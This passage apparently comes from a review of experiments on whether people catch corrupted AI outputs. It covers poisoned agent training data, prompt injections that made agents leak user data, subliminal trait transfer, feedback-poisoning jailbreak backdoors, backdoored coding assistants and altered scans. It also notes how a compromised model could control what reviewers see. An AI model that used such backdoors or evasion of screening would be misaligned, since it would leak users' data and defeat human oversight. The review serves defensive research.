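The attacker does not need access to the recordings. In another version, Boisvert and colleagues put instructions in the web pages and tool outputs that a teacher agent would read while collecting examples. The teacher followed the instructions, and its recordings taught the student to do the same. In the web tasks, two AI judges first filtered the recordings for quality, but enough bad ones got through to compromise the student. The trained student leaked data in 92% of web tests and 100% of customer-service tests. Before training, the same instructions had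 worked on the student 41% and 17% of the time, respectively.

Building on a model someone else had trained was just as risky. When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked in more than 90% of customer-service tests and in every web test.

All the screening in the study was automatic, and most of it did poorly. When the researchers planted the bad examples directly, none of four screening models caught more than 8% of them. The model that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service data, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that such work always involves. A tool that examined the weights flagged every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

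One screening model did much better on the recordings from compromised web pages, catching 69% of the bad examples with no false alarms. It would still have missed more than 370 of them. In the researchers' other web tests, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and about 450 made the backdoor work almost every time.

It is an open question whether people would have done better, but they would be more likely to come across a poisoned example here than in pretraining text. About 450 examples, or 1% of roughly 45,000, made the web backdoor reliable. A random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer spending a minute on each could read the sample in five hours. The reviewer would then have to recognise the bad action, which can be difficult when it appears as one step out of context.

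Reviewers would also need to see the log of the agent's actions, which would show that it had sent the user's data somewhere. Some of the triggers were in parts of the web page that a browser does not display, so a reviewer who looked only at screenshots would see an ordinary shop.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

More careful reading would not help against what Cloud and colleagues called "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researcher tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything else. The researcher then trains a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, after which the student can name cats as its favourite animal far more often than before.

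A love of cats is harmless, and nobody was attacking the student, but a worse trait could pass to a student in the same way. An inspector would see only lists of numbers, all valid answers to the question, with no false label or odd action to reject.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student had different base models, the pretrained models developers built them from. An organisation that cannot inspect the numbers can at least record which base model each of its systems came from, and avoid training one system on another's output when their base models match.

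Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. It appeared when they fine-tuned models with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small addition to the weights. The effect was strongest when this addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that it is an artefact of LoRA. However, their evidence comes from models with public weights, and Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public.

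The student's behaviour also depended on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. In one test, an ordinary model named wolves as its favourite animal 9% of the time. A student trained with the default prompt did so up to 50% of the time when tested with that prompt, but only 13% of the time without it. A tester who left out the prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual, even if they knew to ask about wolves.

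### When the reviewers supply the poison

Human reviewers can also compromise a model. Developers commonly train language models by asking people to choose the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and then scores the language model's answers during training. A dishonest reviewer can therefore teach the reward model something false, which then reaches the language model through the scores.

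Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated dishonest reviewers by altering an existing set of ratings. False ratings on 0.5% of the data were enough to make the reward model score many harmful answers above safe ones when a trigger was present, while its accuracy without the trigger stayed the same. Passing the backdoor on to the finished language model took false ratings on about 5% of the data. That would be hard for one dishonest employee, but perhaps not for someone who controls many accounts at a labelling contractor.

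In the data that Rando and Tramèr used, the same person wrote each question and rated the answers. They suggest giving these jobs to different people so that no one person controls both, but they did not test this. Having a second person check the ratings might also work, since a false rating resembles a false label and Zeng's inspectors caught about nine in ten false labels. But people disagree about which answer is better far more often than about whether a picture shows a frog, so a false rating could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

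### Inspecting the model instead of its data

People have done better when they could experiment on the finished model. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (2020), Sun, Agarwal and Kolter asked 15 people to decide which of 50 image classifiers contained a backdoor. The participants had a background in computer science but were not professional analysts and did not know about backdoor attacks beforehand. Each first studied ten practice classifiers with the correct answers.

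Five of the participants used a tool that alters a picture until a smoothed version of the classifier changes its answer. When the classifier is poisoned, the altered picture often contains a patch of colour related to the trigger. Participants could copy a suspicious patch onto other pictures to see whether it also fooled the original classifier. This group judged 89% of the classifiers correctly. A second group used the same procedure on the unsmoothed classifier, which produces pictures that are harder to read, and scored 68%. The third group saw only maps of which parts of a picture had influenced the classifier, and scored 52%.

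The first group probably succeeded largely because they could test their suspicions. The patches they chose fooled poisoned classifiers 97% of the time and clean ones 6% of the time, so participants usually got a clear answer. Patches that the researchers cut out at random fooled poisoned classifiers only 8% of the time, which suggests that the participants' judgement helped. Zeng's labellers had to decide by eye and could not check whether they were right.

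Sun and colleagues argue that a person is valuable here because an attacker could design a trigger to fool an automatic detector. They also think the extra time is acceptable because training and running a classifier already take much longer. But each group had only five people, and the classifiers came from the simplest round of a public benchmark. The method looks for small patches and does not directly apply to other triggers, such as a colour filter over the whole picture. The study reports overall accuracy without separating the catch rate from the false-alarm rate. Participants identified the poisoned classifiers but did not repair them.

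Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) found in *Pick your Poison* that an attacker who poisons more of the data makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. When they poisoned five of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set, the backdoor worked 69% of the time, and their detection software scored 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 99% of the time and the score rose to 0.80. People may not see the difference by eye, but an alarm from the software gives them a reason to investigate, retrain or reject the model.

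Their repair method retrains the model on a small set of trusted images. It needed 500 images on CIFAR-10 and about 31,000 on ImageNet, a much larger collection. It neutralized all six published attacks they tested while lowering accuracy by no more than two percentage points. On CLIP, a much larger model, the repair failed against most attacks with the amount of trusted data they tried, although the software could still detect that something was wrong.

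Someone has to assemble the trusted images, and this may be a better use of people than searching for poison. Zeng's results suggest that these people should take new photographs or use a source they already trust, because if they pick normal-looking images from the suspect data, they will probably include poisoned ones.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested an attacker who controls the model's weights, and this attacker largely avoided the trade-off. The backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after the attempted repair, and the detection score was no higher than 0.66. A company that downloads a finished model from a stranger is exposed to this attack. Checking the training data would not protect the company, because the data could be clean.

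## Experiments on people acting on wrong or manipulated advice

If nobody finds the tampering in the data or the model, the person deciding whether to act on the output has the next chance to stop a corrupted decision. Few researchers have tested whether people catch deliberate attacks. Three studies from 2019 to 2023 did, one with developers who received insecure code and two with radiologists who received altered scans. Other researchers have tested ordinary wrong advice, where nobody was trying to hide the error.

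### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 30 professional developers were given three short programming jobs. The developers worked for three software companies and had ten years of experience on average, and 12 of them specialised in cybersecurity. Ten used a code generator, which writes a block of code from a plain-English description. Ten more used a completion tool, which suggests how to finish the line someone is typing. The remaining ten had no AI tool.

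The developers did not know that the researchers had planted a backdoor in the model behind both tools. They had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the internet address of a domain name. Ordinary phrases that these tasks called for, such as "sql query", triggered insecure suggestions. The insecure code completed the tasks correctly, so anyone who only ran it would see nothing wrong.

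The suggestions contained four flaws across the three jobs. The table shows how often each flaw appeared in the finished code, whether it came from the tool or from the developer.

| Flaw | Code generator | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| Outsiders can insert database commands | 90% | 80% | 90% |
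| Outsiders can run system commands | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Developers with the code generator put 33 of the 40 planted flaws (four per developer) into their code, so they caught at most seven, or about 18%. One of the seven hardly counts as a catch, because the developer had decided not to open the tool for that job. In another case, the developer rejected the tool's fixed key but then wrote a fixed key himself.

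Nine in ten developers without AI also left their code open to database commands, so the attack made no difference for that flaw. On the other three flaws, the generator group's code was insecure 83% of the time, compared with 25% for the no-tool group. Some of this gap may come from using any AI assistant, because no group had an uncompromised one. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which the ordinary version of GitHub Copilot, a commercial assistant, wrote vulnerable programs about 40% of the time in security-sensitive tasks.

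People with the completion tool accepted only 13 of the 40 planted flaws, but not because they were more vigilant. Most of them began by searching the web, and the tool made no suggestion when they pasted in complete code. One developer had already chosen a safe encryption mode when he ran into an unrelated error. While he was fixing the error, the tool suggested the weak mode, and he accepted it.

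Most of the generator group skimmed the code, ran it and submitted it if the output was right. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood the code they had submitted. When the researchers asked afterwards, the cybersecurity specialists mostly knew about the dangers, but they had concentrated on getting the code to work. One said, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding."

Four specialists and six other developers were too few to settle whether expertise helped. With the generator, the specialists accepted 11 of 16 planted flaws and the other developers accepted 22 of 24. The specialists' better result came from only two of them, since the other two accepted every planted flaw. With the completion tool, the specialists did worse, accepting 9 of 16 while the other developers accepted 4 of 24.

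People's stated trust in a tool may also be a poor guide to how they use it. Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, who said they trusted completion tools more than code generators. The developers in the experiment took far more bad code from the generator. The two groups were different people, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they fit the approach of Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* defines overreliance by behaviour, such as accepting a wrong output, and treats trust as a separate attitude. Time pressure can make people rely on a tool they do not trust.

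### Radiologists shown altered scans

An attacker can also change a model's input instead of the model itself. *CT-GAN* (2019) presents software that adds tumours to CT scans of the lungs or removes them, and tests it on three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. They diagnosed 80 scans, spending about ten minutes on each. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30.

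The radiologists made only one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans. But when the software had added cancer, they diagnosed it in 89 of 90 readings, and when it had removed cancer, they found none in 81 of 90. (The paper's text gives a 95.8% success rate for removals, which is higher than its table of results by patient implies.) They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Afterwards, only one of them mentioned anything odd, which was noise near one of the removals.

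The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans to search for tampering. Added tumours now fooled them 70% of the time instead of 99%, partly because one radiologist had spotted a telltale pattern. Removals still fooled them 90% of the time. The radiologists also suspected a removal in five of 23 places where nobody had removed anything.

The warning helped mainly with additions, probably because an added tumour gives a radiologist something to examine, while a removal leaves ordinary-looking tissue and no reason to look twice. The bearings missing from the depot's stock order are similarly easy to overlook.

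*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar attack on mammograms. The altered images fooled an AI diagnosis model in 69% of the cases it had previously classified correctly. Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each one as real, not real or unsure. They did not make a diagnosis or see any advice from the AI.

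| Years in breast imaging | Altered images caught | Real images not accepted as real |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 6% |
| 13 | 51% | 35% |
| 12 | 35% | under 1% |
| 7 | 71% | 6% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 39% |

On average, the radiologists caught 46% of the altered images and wrongly doubted 17% of the real ones, but individual results varied widely. The least experienced radiologist doubted real images almost as often as altered ones, so she was close to guessing. The one with seven years of experience did best, ahead of three colleagues with nearly twice as much experience. The two who spent the most time had the lowest overall accuracy.

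The false alarms would matter more in a hospital, where altered images would be rare. If one image in 1,000 were altered, only about one in 375 alarms would be correct at the average rates, and the hospital would soon stop investigating the alarms. The radiologist with 12 years of experience caught only about a third of the altered images, but she might be the most useful of the five reviewers because she almost never doubted a real image.

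Zhou and colleagues also showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and then tested them on a new set. The average catch rate rose from 46% to 49%, and the false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 22%. Two of the radiologists caught clearly more altered images after this training, but the least experienced one caught fewer.

These results limit Danks's argument that people will see through an attack because they can tell a turtle from a rifle. Zhou and colleagues agree that if an attacker adds noise that affects only the AI, an expert who looks at the image can see that the AI's answer doesn't match it. But in both scan experiments, the software changed the part of the image that a diagnosis depends on, which misled both people and machines. An attacker who expects a human reviewer has good reason to alter the image in this way.

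### Wrong advice from a system that seems reliable

The radiologists in those two experiments judged the images without help. In many jobs, a reviewer sees the evidence and the model's answer together, and a wrong answer can lead them to abandon a correct judgement.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

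The group sizes below come from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. The results come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct grade when the advice was right | Correct grade when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
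| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the catch rate, but it may be slightly too low because a radiologist who rejected the wrong grade and chose another wrong one would count as a failure. The third column gives a rough false-alarm rate of just under one in five, which is how often radiologists departed from correct advice.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI system when it suggested too high a grade, and were less confident in their own grades, according to AuntMinnie's trade press report *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*. In practice, such errors would send healthy women for further tests. An attacker could exploit this to flood a hospital with unnecessary work.

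The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the attack that Fan and colleagues simulated, in which a run of good answers builds trust before a bad one. The resemblance is only partial because the researchers did not test a group that saw errors from the beginning. The 30% error rate is also so high that a hospital would probably notice it in a real product, while radiologists might check a more accurate product even less.

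Dratsch and colleagues' figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without an AI system's marks. Some marks were false alarms, such as one on a harmless widening where a small artery begins, a mistake that software could easily make without an attacker.

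On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the correct rating was "unremarkable". The least experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers gave it 18 times alone and 14 times with the mark, and very experienced readers gave it 19 times in both conditions.

Experience protected readers more in the aneurysm study than in the mammogram study, where even the very experienced radiologists graded more than half of the images wrongly after bad advice. Both experienced groups were small, and their tasks differed. Deciding whether a marked spot is an aneurysm may be easier than choosing an exact grade on a scale of five or more points.

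### Why average accuracy is not a catch rate

Studies of people working with AI often report average accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. A reviewer can score well on this measure without catching any errors. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts every answer will also have an accuracy of 95%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put questions to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, and to non-experts they recruited online. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI system. Nobody had tampered with the model, so its errors were accidental.

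The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed a new group of participants its two most likely answers to each, with short explanations. On 122 test questions, people were right 28% of the time without this help and 38% with it, about the same as the model alone. But most of the improvement came from questions that the model had answered correctly.

| Condition | Accuracy where the model was right (46 questions) | Accuracy where the model was wrong (76 questions) |
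|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Saw the model's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Worked on parts of the question | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers raised participants' accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, and participants adopted the model's suggestion in 61% of those cases.

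They rejected it in the other 39%, but then gave the correct answer only 29% of the time. Whether such a rejection is useful depends on the job. An engineer who refuses to approve a longer inspection interval has prevented the harm even without knowing the right interval, but a radiologist who rejects the AI's diagnosis still has to make one.

A third group worked on parts of each question. The model divided the question, answered the parts it was confident about, left the others to a person, and then combined all the answers into one. Participants saw the model's proposed answers to the parts but not its answer to the whole question. This avoided the lopsided effect of showing people the full answers, but it did not help them catch errors, and accuracy was no better than without help on either kind of question.

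This method failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about gardening, none about the tutor's behaviour. That mistake was unintentional, but a compromised model could do the same deliberately if it controlled what the reviewer saw.

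The model's confidence also did not reliably show when a person should step in. Organisations could save time by having people review only the decisions that a model is unsure about. In a larger test with 952 questions, people were right and the model wrong on 85, but a rule based on the model's confidence referred only nine of those to a person. On the deception questions, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A backdoor could make this worse, because an attacker can train a model to give the corrupted answer confidently.

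Counting how often people adopt the wrong suggestion itself is a better measure than average accuracy because it can separate following bad advice from making ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation that does this with radiology residents (doctors still in specialist training). The researchers gave the residents deliberately wrong risk estimates and counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's wrong interpretation or wrong treatment recommendation.

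### The results side by side

The table gives the catch rate from each experiment, or the nearest available measure.

| Study | Reviewers | Source of the error | Catch rate or nearest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 10 developers with a code generator, not warned | Planted, to imitate an attack | About 18% of planted flaws kept out |
| *CT-GAN* | 3 radiologists, not warned | Planted, to imitate an attack | 1% of readings with added cancer, 10% with removed cancer |
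| *CT-GAN* | The same 3 radiologists, warned | Planted, to imitate an attack | 30% for additions, 10% for removals |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5 radiologists asked to spot fakes | Planted, to imitate an attack | 29% to 71% of altered images |
| *Automation Bias in Mammography* | 27 radiologists, not warned | Planted, as ordinary wrong advice | Correct grade in 20%, 25% and 46% of cases, by rising experience |
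| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers | False alarms from an AI system, no attack | "Unremarkable" rating in 23%, 47% and 63% of readings, by rising experience |
| Xu and colleagues | 46 people without specialist knowledge | The model's own errors | 39% of wrong suggestions rejected |

These rates would not reliably stop a cascade. In the earlier example of full review with m = 1.5, the cascade shrinks only if reviewers catch more than a third of corrupted decisions. At the inexperienced radiologists' rate of 20%, R would be 1.2 and the cascade would grow. At the very experienced radiologists' rate of 46%, R would be about 0.8 and the cascade would shrink, with an expected total of between five and six corrupted decisions.

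The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether people catch accidental errors more often than errors planted by an attacker. A fair comparison would give the same reviewers the same task, with accidental errors in some cases and planted errors in others, but none of these experiments did that.

### From planted errors to real attacks

Real attackers could do better than the experimenters by choosing errors that people are likely to miss. In the coding study, nine in ten developers wrote flawed database queries without any AI, so they were unlikely to object when the tool did the same. An attacker gains little if the target would have written the flaw anyway, but a backdoor can spread it to code that a more careful developer would have written correctly. Someone attacking a hospital could remove tumours from scans rather than add them, since even radiologists who had been warned rarely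 noticed removals.

Attackers can also keep their errors rare. In the first CT trial, the researchers altered three-quarters of the scans. Half of the mammograms in Zhou and colleagues' main test were fake, and 30% of the suggestions in the later part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were wrong. As with the labellers who inspected training data, real reviewers would probably see far fewer errors. The radiologist who found a telltale pattern in the added tumours might not have noticed it after seeing only one.

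However, professionals at work may be more careful than people in an experiment. The developers in the study by Oh and colleagues received $12 for tasks unrelated to their own products, and several were in a hurry. Insecure code would have had no consequences for them. The study also tested only the developer, as the last line of defence. In a company, coworkers might review the code and automatic tools might scan it before release.

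Radiologists also have more information in a hospital than they had in these experiments. Zhou and colleagues point out that radiologists can consult a patient's history, clinical notes and earlier images. A tumour that disappears between two scans should raise questions, unless the attacker has also altered the older scan.

Greater care would probably help the developers more than the radiologists. Many of the developers did not look for security flaws, and some could have found them if they had looked. The CT radiologists were already careful, as their near-perfect results on untouched scans show, but they still missed almost all of the tampering. They needed independent evidence, such as a second scan from another machine or a copy the attacker could not reach.

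Training might help in organisations that can insist on it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create "a false sense of security". But she thinks armed forces could manage the risks of AI better than companies because they control how their people train, test equipment and follow procedures. Her essay includes no measurements of reviewers. The experiments give this view only mixed support. Cybersecurity specialists accepted many of the planted flaws, and a short lesson on altered mammograms barely raised the average catch rate. However, neither group had practised for months on the system they were checking, as a military crew might.

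## Experiments on ways to help reviewers catch more

In several of those experiments, reviewers saw the model's answer before forming their own, and nothing made them slow down. Researchers have tried changing both conditions, as well as adding explanations, training, planted test items and rules for choosing which cases people see. Most of these trials used accidental errors or simulated a malfunction, so their results may not carry over to attacks.

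### Judging before seeing the model's answer

People who see a recommendation first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the model's can at least form it independently.

Having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the AI's had a small effect in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the results and could revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results immediately reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings that experts tend to agree about, the radiologists who judged first were right in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong,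 compared with 62% for the others. With so few participants, that difference could be due to chance, and the AI's errors were accidental rather than deliberate.

Judging first did not help in a newer trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, then 50% and finally zero.

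The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases, so the physicians' accuracy was also the rate at which they caught its errors. That rate was 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who answered before seeing it. The second group's unaided answers had not become less accurate, but the physicians had lost confidence in them and often switched to the AI's. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers had also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused the physicians. The researchers were simulating a malfunction, although they mention cyberattacks as a possible cause.

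The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Confidence may explain the difference, since the radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and almost half of the physicians had none. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%.

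An organisation can record reviewers' first answers, even if they later abandon them, and count how often those answers conflict with the model's. Suppose unaided reviewers are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the model's. They would disagree with a 90% accurate model in about 26% of cases. If the model were always wrong, the disagreement rate would be 80%. A manager could see that increase even if no reviewer noticed anything, but a backdoor that affects one case in a thousand would barely change the rate.

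### Independent second opinions

Another option is to hide the model's answer from reviewers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. They used more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The procedure was 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice.

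However, it was worse for catching a model's errors. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 11.9 points where it was wrong. Overall accuracy improved because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. People who received the same kind of wrong advice directly stuck to their own correct answer 80% of the time.

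This is probably because cases that mislead an AI by accident are often hard for people too. A backdoor can make the model get easy cases wrong, such as a bearing that any inspector would call worn, and a second inspector would probably agree with the first on those. But an attacker who knows about the tiebreaker could choose hard cases. An organisation worried about attacks could let any disagreement block the decision until someone investigates, so that the model and one mistaken person cannot outvote a person who is right. That would raise both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

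The procedure takes a lot of human work because a person judges every case from scratch and 22% to 49% of cases need a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled people for the tiebreaks.

Breast screening has long used independent second opinions, without AI. In many European countries, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms in which the second radiologist did not know the first one's decision. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but also recalled 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. Finding each additional cancer therefore took about 1,200 extra readings and led to six or seven false alarms.

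*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that second readers who can't see the first reader's decision recall more women and find more cancers than those who can. Yet British reporting systems let the second reader see that decision, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* notes that the latest European guidelines no longer recommend hiding it in routine screening. These studies concern natural tumours that one person overlooked. A second radiologist would add little against the altered scans described earlier, because both would see the same false image.

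### Forcing a pause or a reason

A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a delay, that interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation. The idea came from medicine and aviation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

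Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

| Condition | Chose the right ingredient to replace | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
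|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice and explanation at once | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing design | 27% | 48% |

The catch rate therefore rose from 36% to 52%, but people still did much better on these questions with no AI at all. Over all questions, forcing people to think made no difference to accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) attributes this to people also rejecting more correct advice when they are forced to think.

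Participants trusted and liked the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its errors best, so staff might try to bypass an effective design. A 30-second wait would also double the length of a 30-second review.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither.

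According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who got those questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the only group they differed from by a statistically significant amount was the "what if" group, which accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumptions questions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions didn't reliably show what worked.

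*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites another failure, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias among 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Its authors say they know of no test of forcing against manipulation in longer conversations with AI. The experiments by Buçinca and Ghosh planted ordinary mistakes and did not imitate an attacker.

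### Explanations

A reviewer might spot a flaw in a model's reasoning if the model explains it, but people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al.) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. In a maze, for example, a highlighted route is quick to check, while a long written description may take as much work as solving the maze.

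For the helicopter depot, this suggests that a marked photograph of the bearing's surface would be more useful than a paragraph about why the bearing is serviceable. It would also save the inspector time. Explanations that are tedious to check take up time and may only reassure reviewers.

Better explanations do not remove the need for independent judgement. Four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues used included advice with explanations, in 16 versions. Their procedure of separate judgements was more accurate than 11 of these versions, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. These three all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews and, on their own, were barely better than chance.

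These studies did not test explanations from a compromised model. An attacker who controls the model may also control its explanation, and could train the model to point at an undamaged part of the bearing. A reviewer should therefore be able to check the explanation against evidence that the model did not produce or select.

### Why people miss rare errors

Even a careful reviewer who judges independently may miss something that almost never appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for a target among other objects on a cluttered background. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

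In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that people miss more targets because they need more evidence before they say one is present, not because they become worse at telling targets from other objects. As a result, they also raise fewer false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offered a less worrying explanation. In their experiment, the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty button presses.

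In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Hasty button presses are unlikely to explain these results.

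Catch rates from experiments with many planted errors are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in real attacks, and the difference could determine whether a cascade grows. If each corrupted decision triggers four more and people review them all, a catch rate of 88% gives R = 0.48 and the cascade dies out, while a rate of 70% gives R = 1.2 and it grows.

### Inserting known errors

Airports use a technique called threat image projection to counter the rarity of real threats. Software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-rays of real bags, and screeners press a button when they see a threat. They then learn from a message whether the threat they spotted was artificial, or that they missed an artificial one. This also gives screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide.

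Inserting artificial threats also lets managers measure the catch rate, because they know how many threats they inserted. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) evaluated this use in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. They recommended combining results over many images, because each screener sees too few in a short period for a reliable score. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and adjusting scores for the difficulty of each image. Their evaluation did not establish how much the insertions improve attention.

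The same method could work for reviewers of AI decisions. Adding 50 known errors to every 1,000 real decisions would increase the workload by 5%. If a reviewer caught 70 of the first 100 known errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between about 60% and 80%. The software would have to withdraw every inserted error after the review, because a missed one could start a cascade.

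Inserted threats imitate deliberate concealment, so this remedy resembles a real attack more closely than most do. But the score measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of threat in the library. Reviewers who regularly see artificial false labels may become good at finding them and still miss a poisoned image whose label is correct.

### Training on known failures

Training can also show people that a reliable system sometimes fails. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw a few wrong diagnoses, which the researchers had planted to imitate malfunctions. They later checked the software's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

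In the follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert through later periods when targets were rare and they got no feedback. A reviewer could refresh such training with a few minutes of practice at intervals during a shift.

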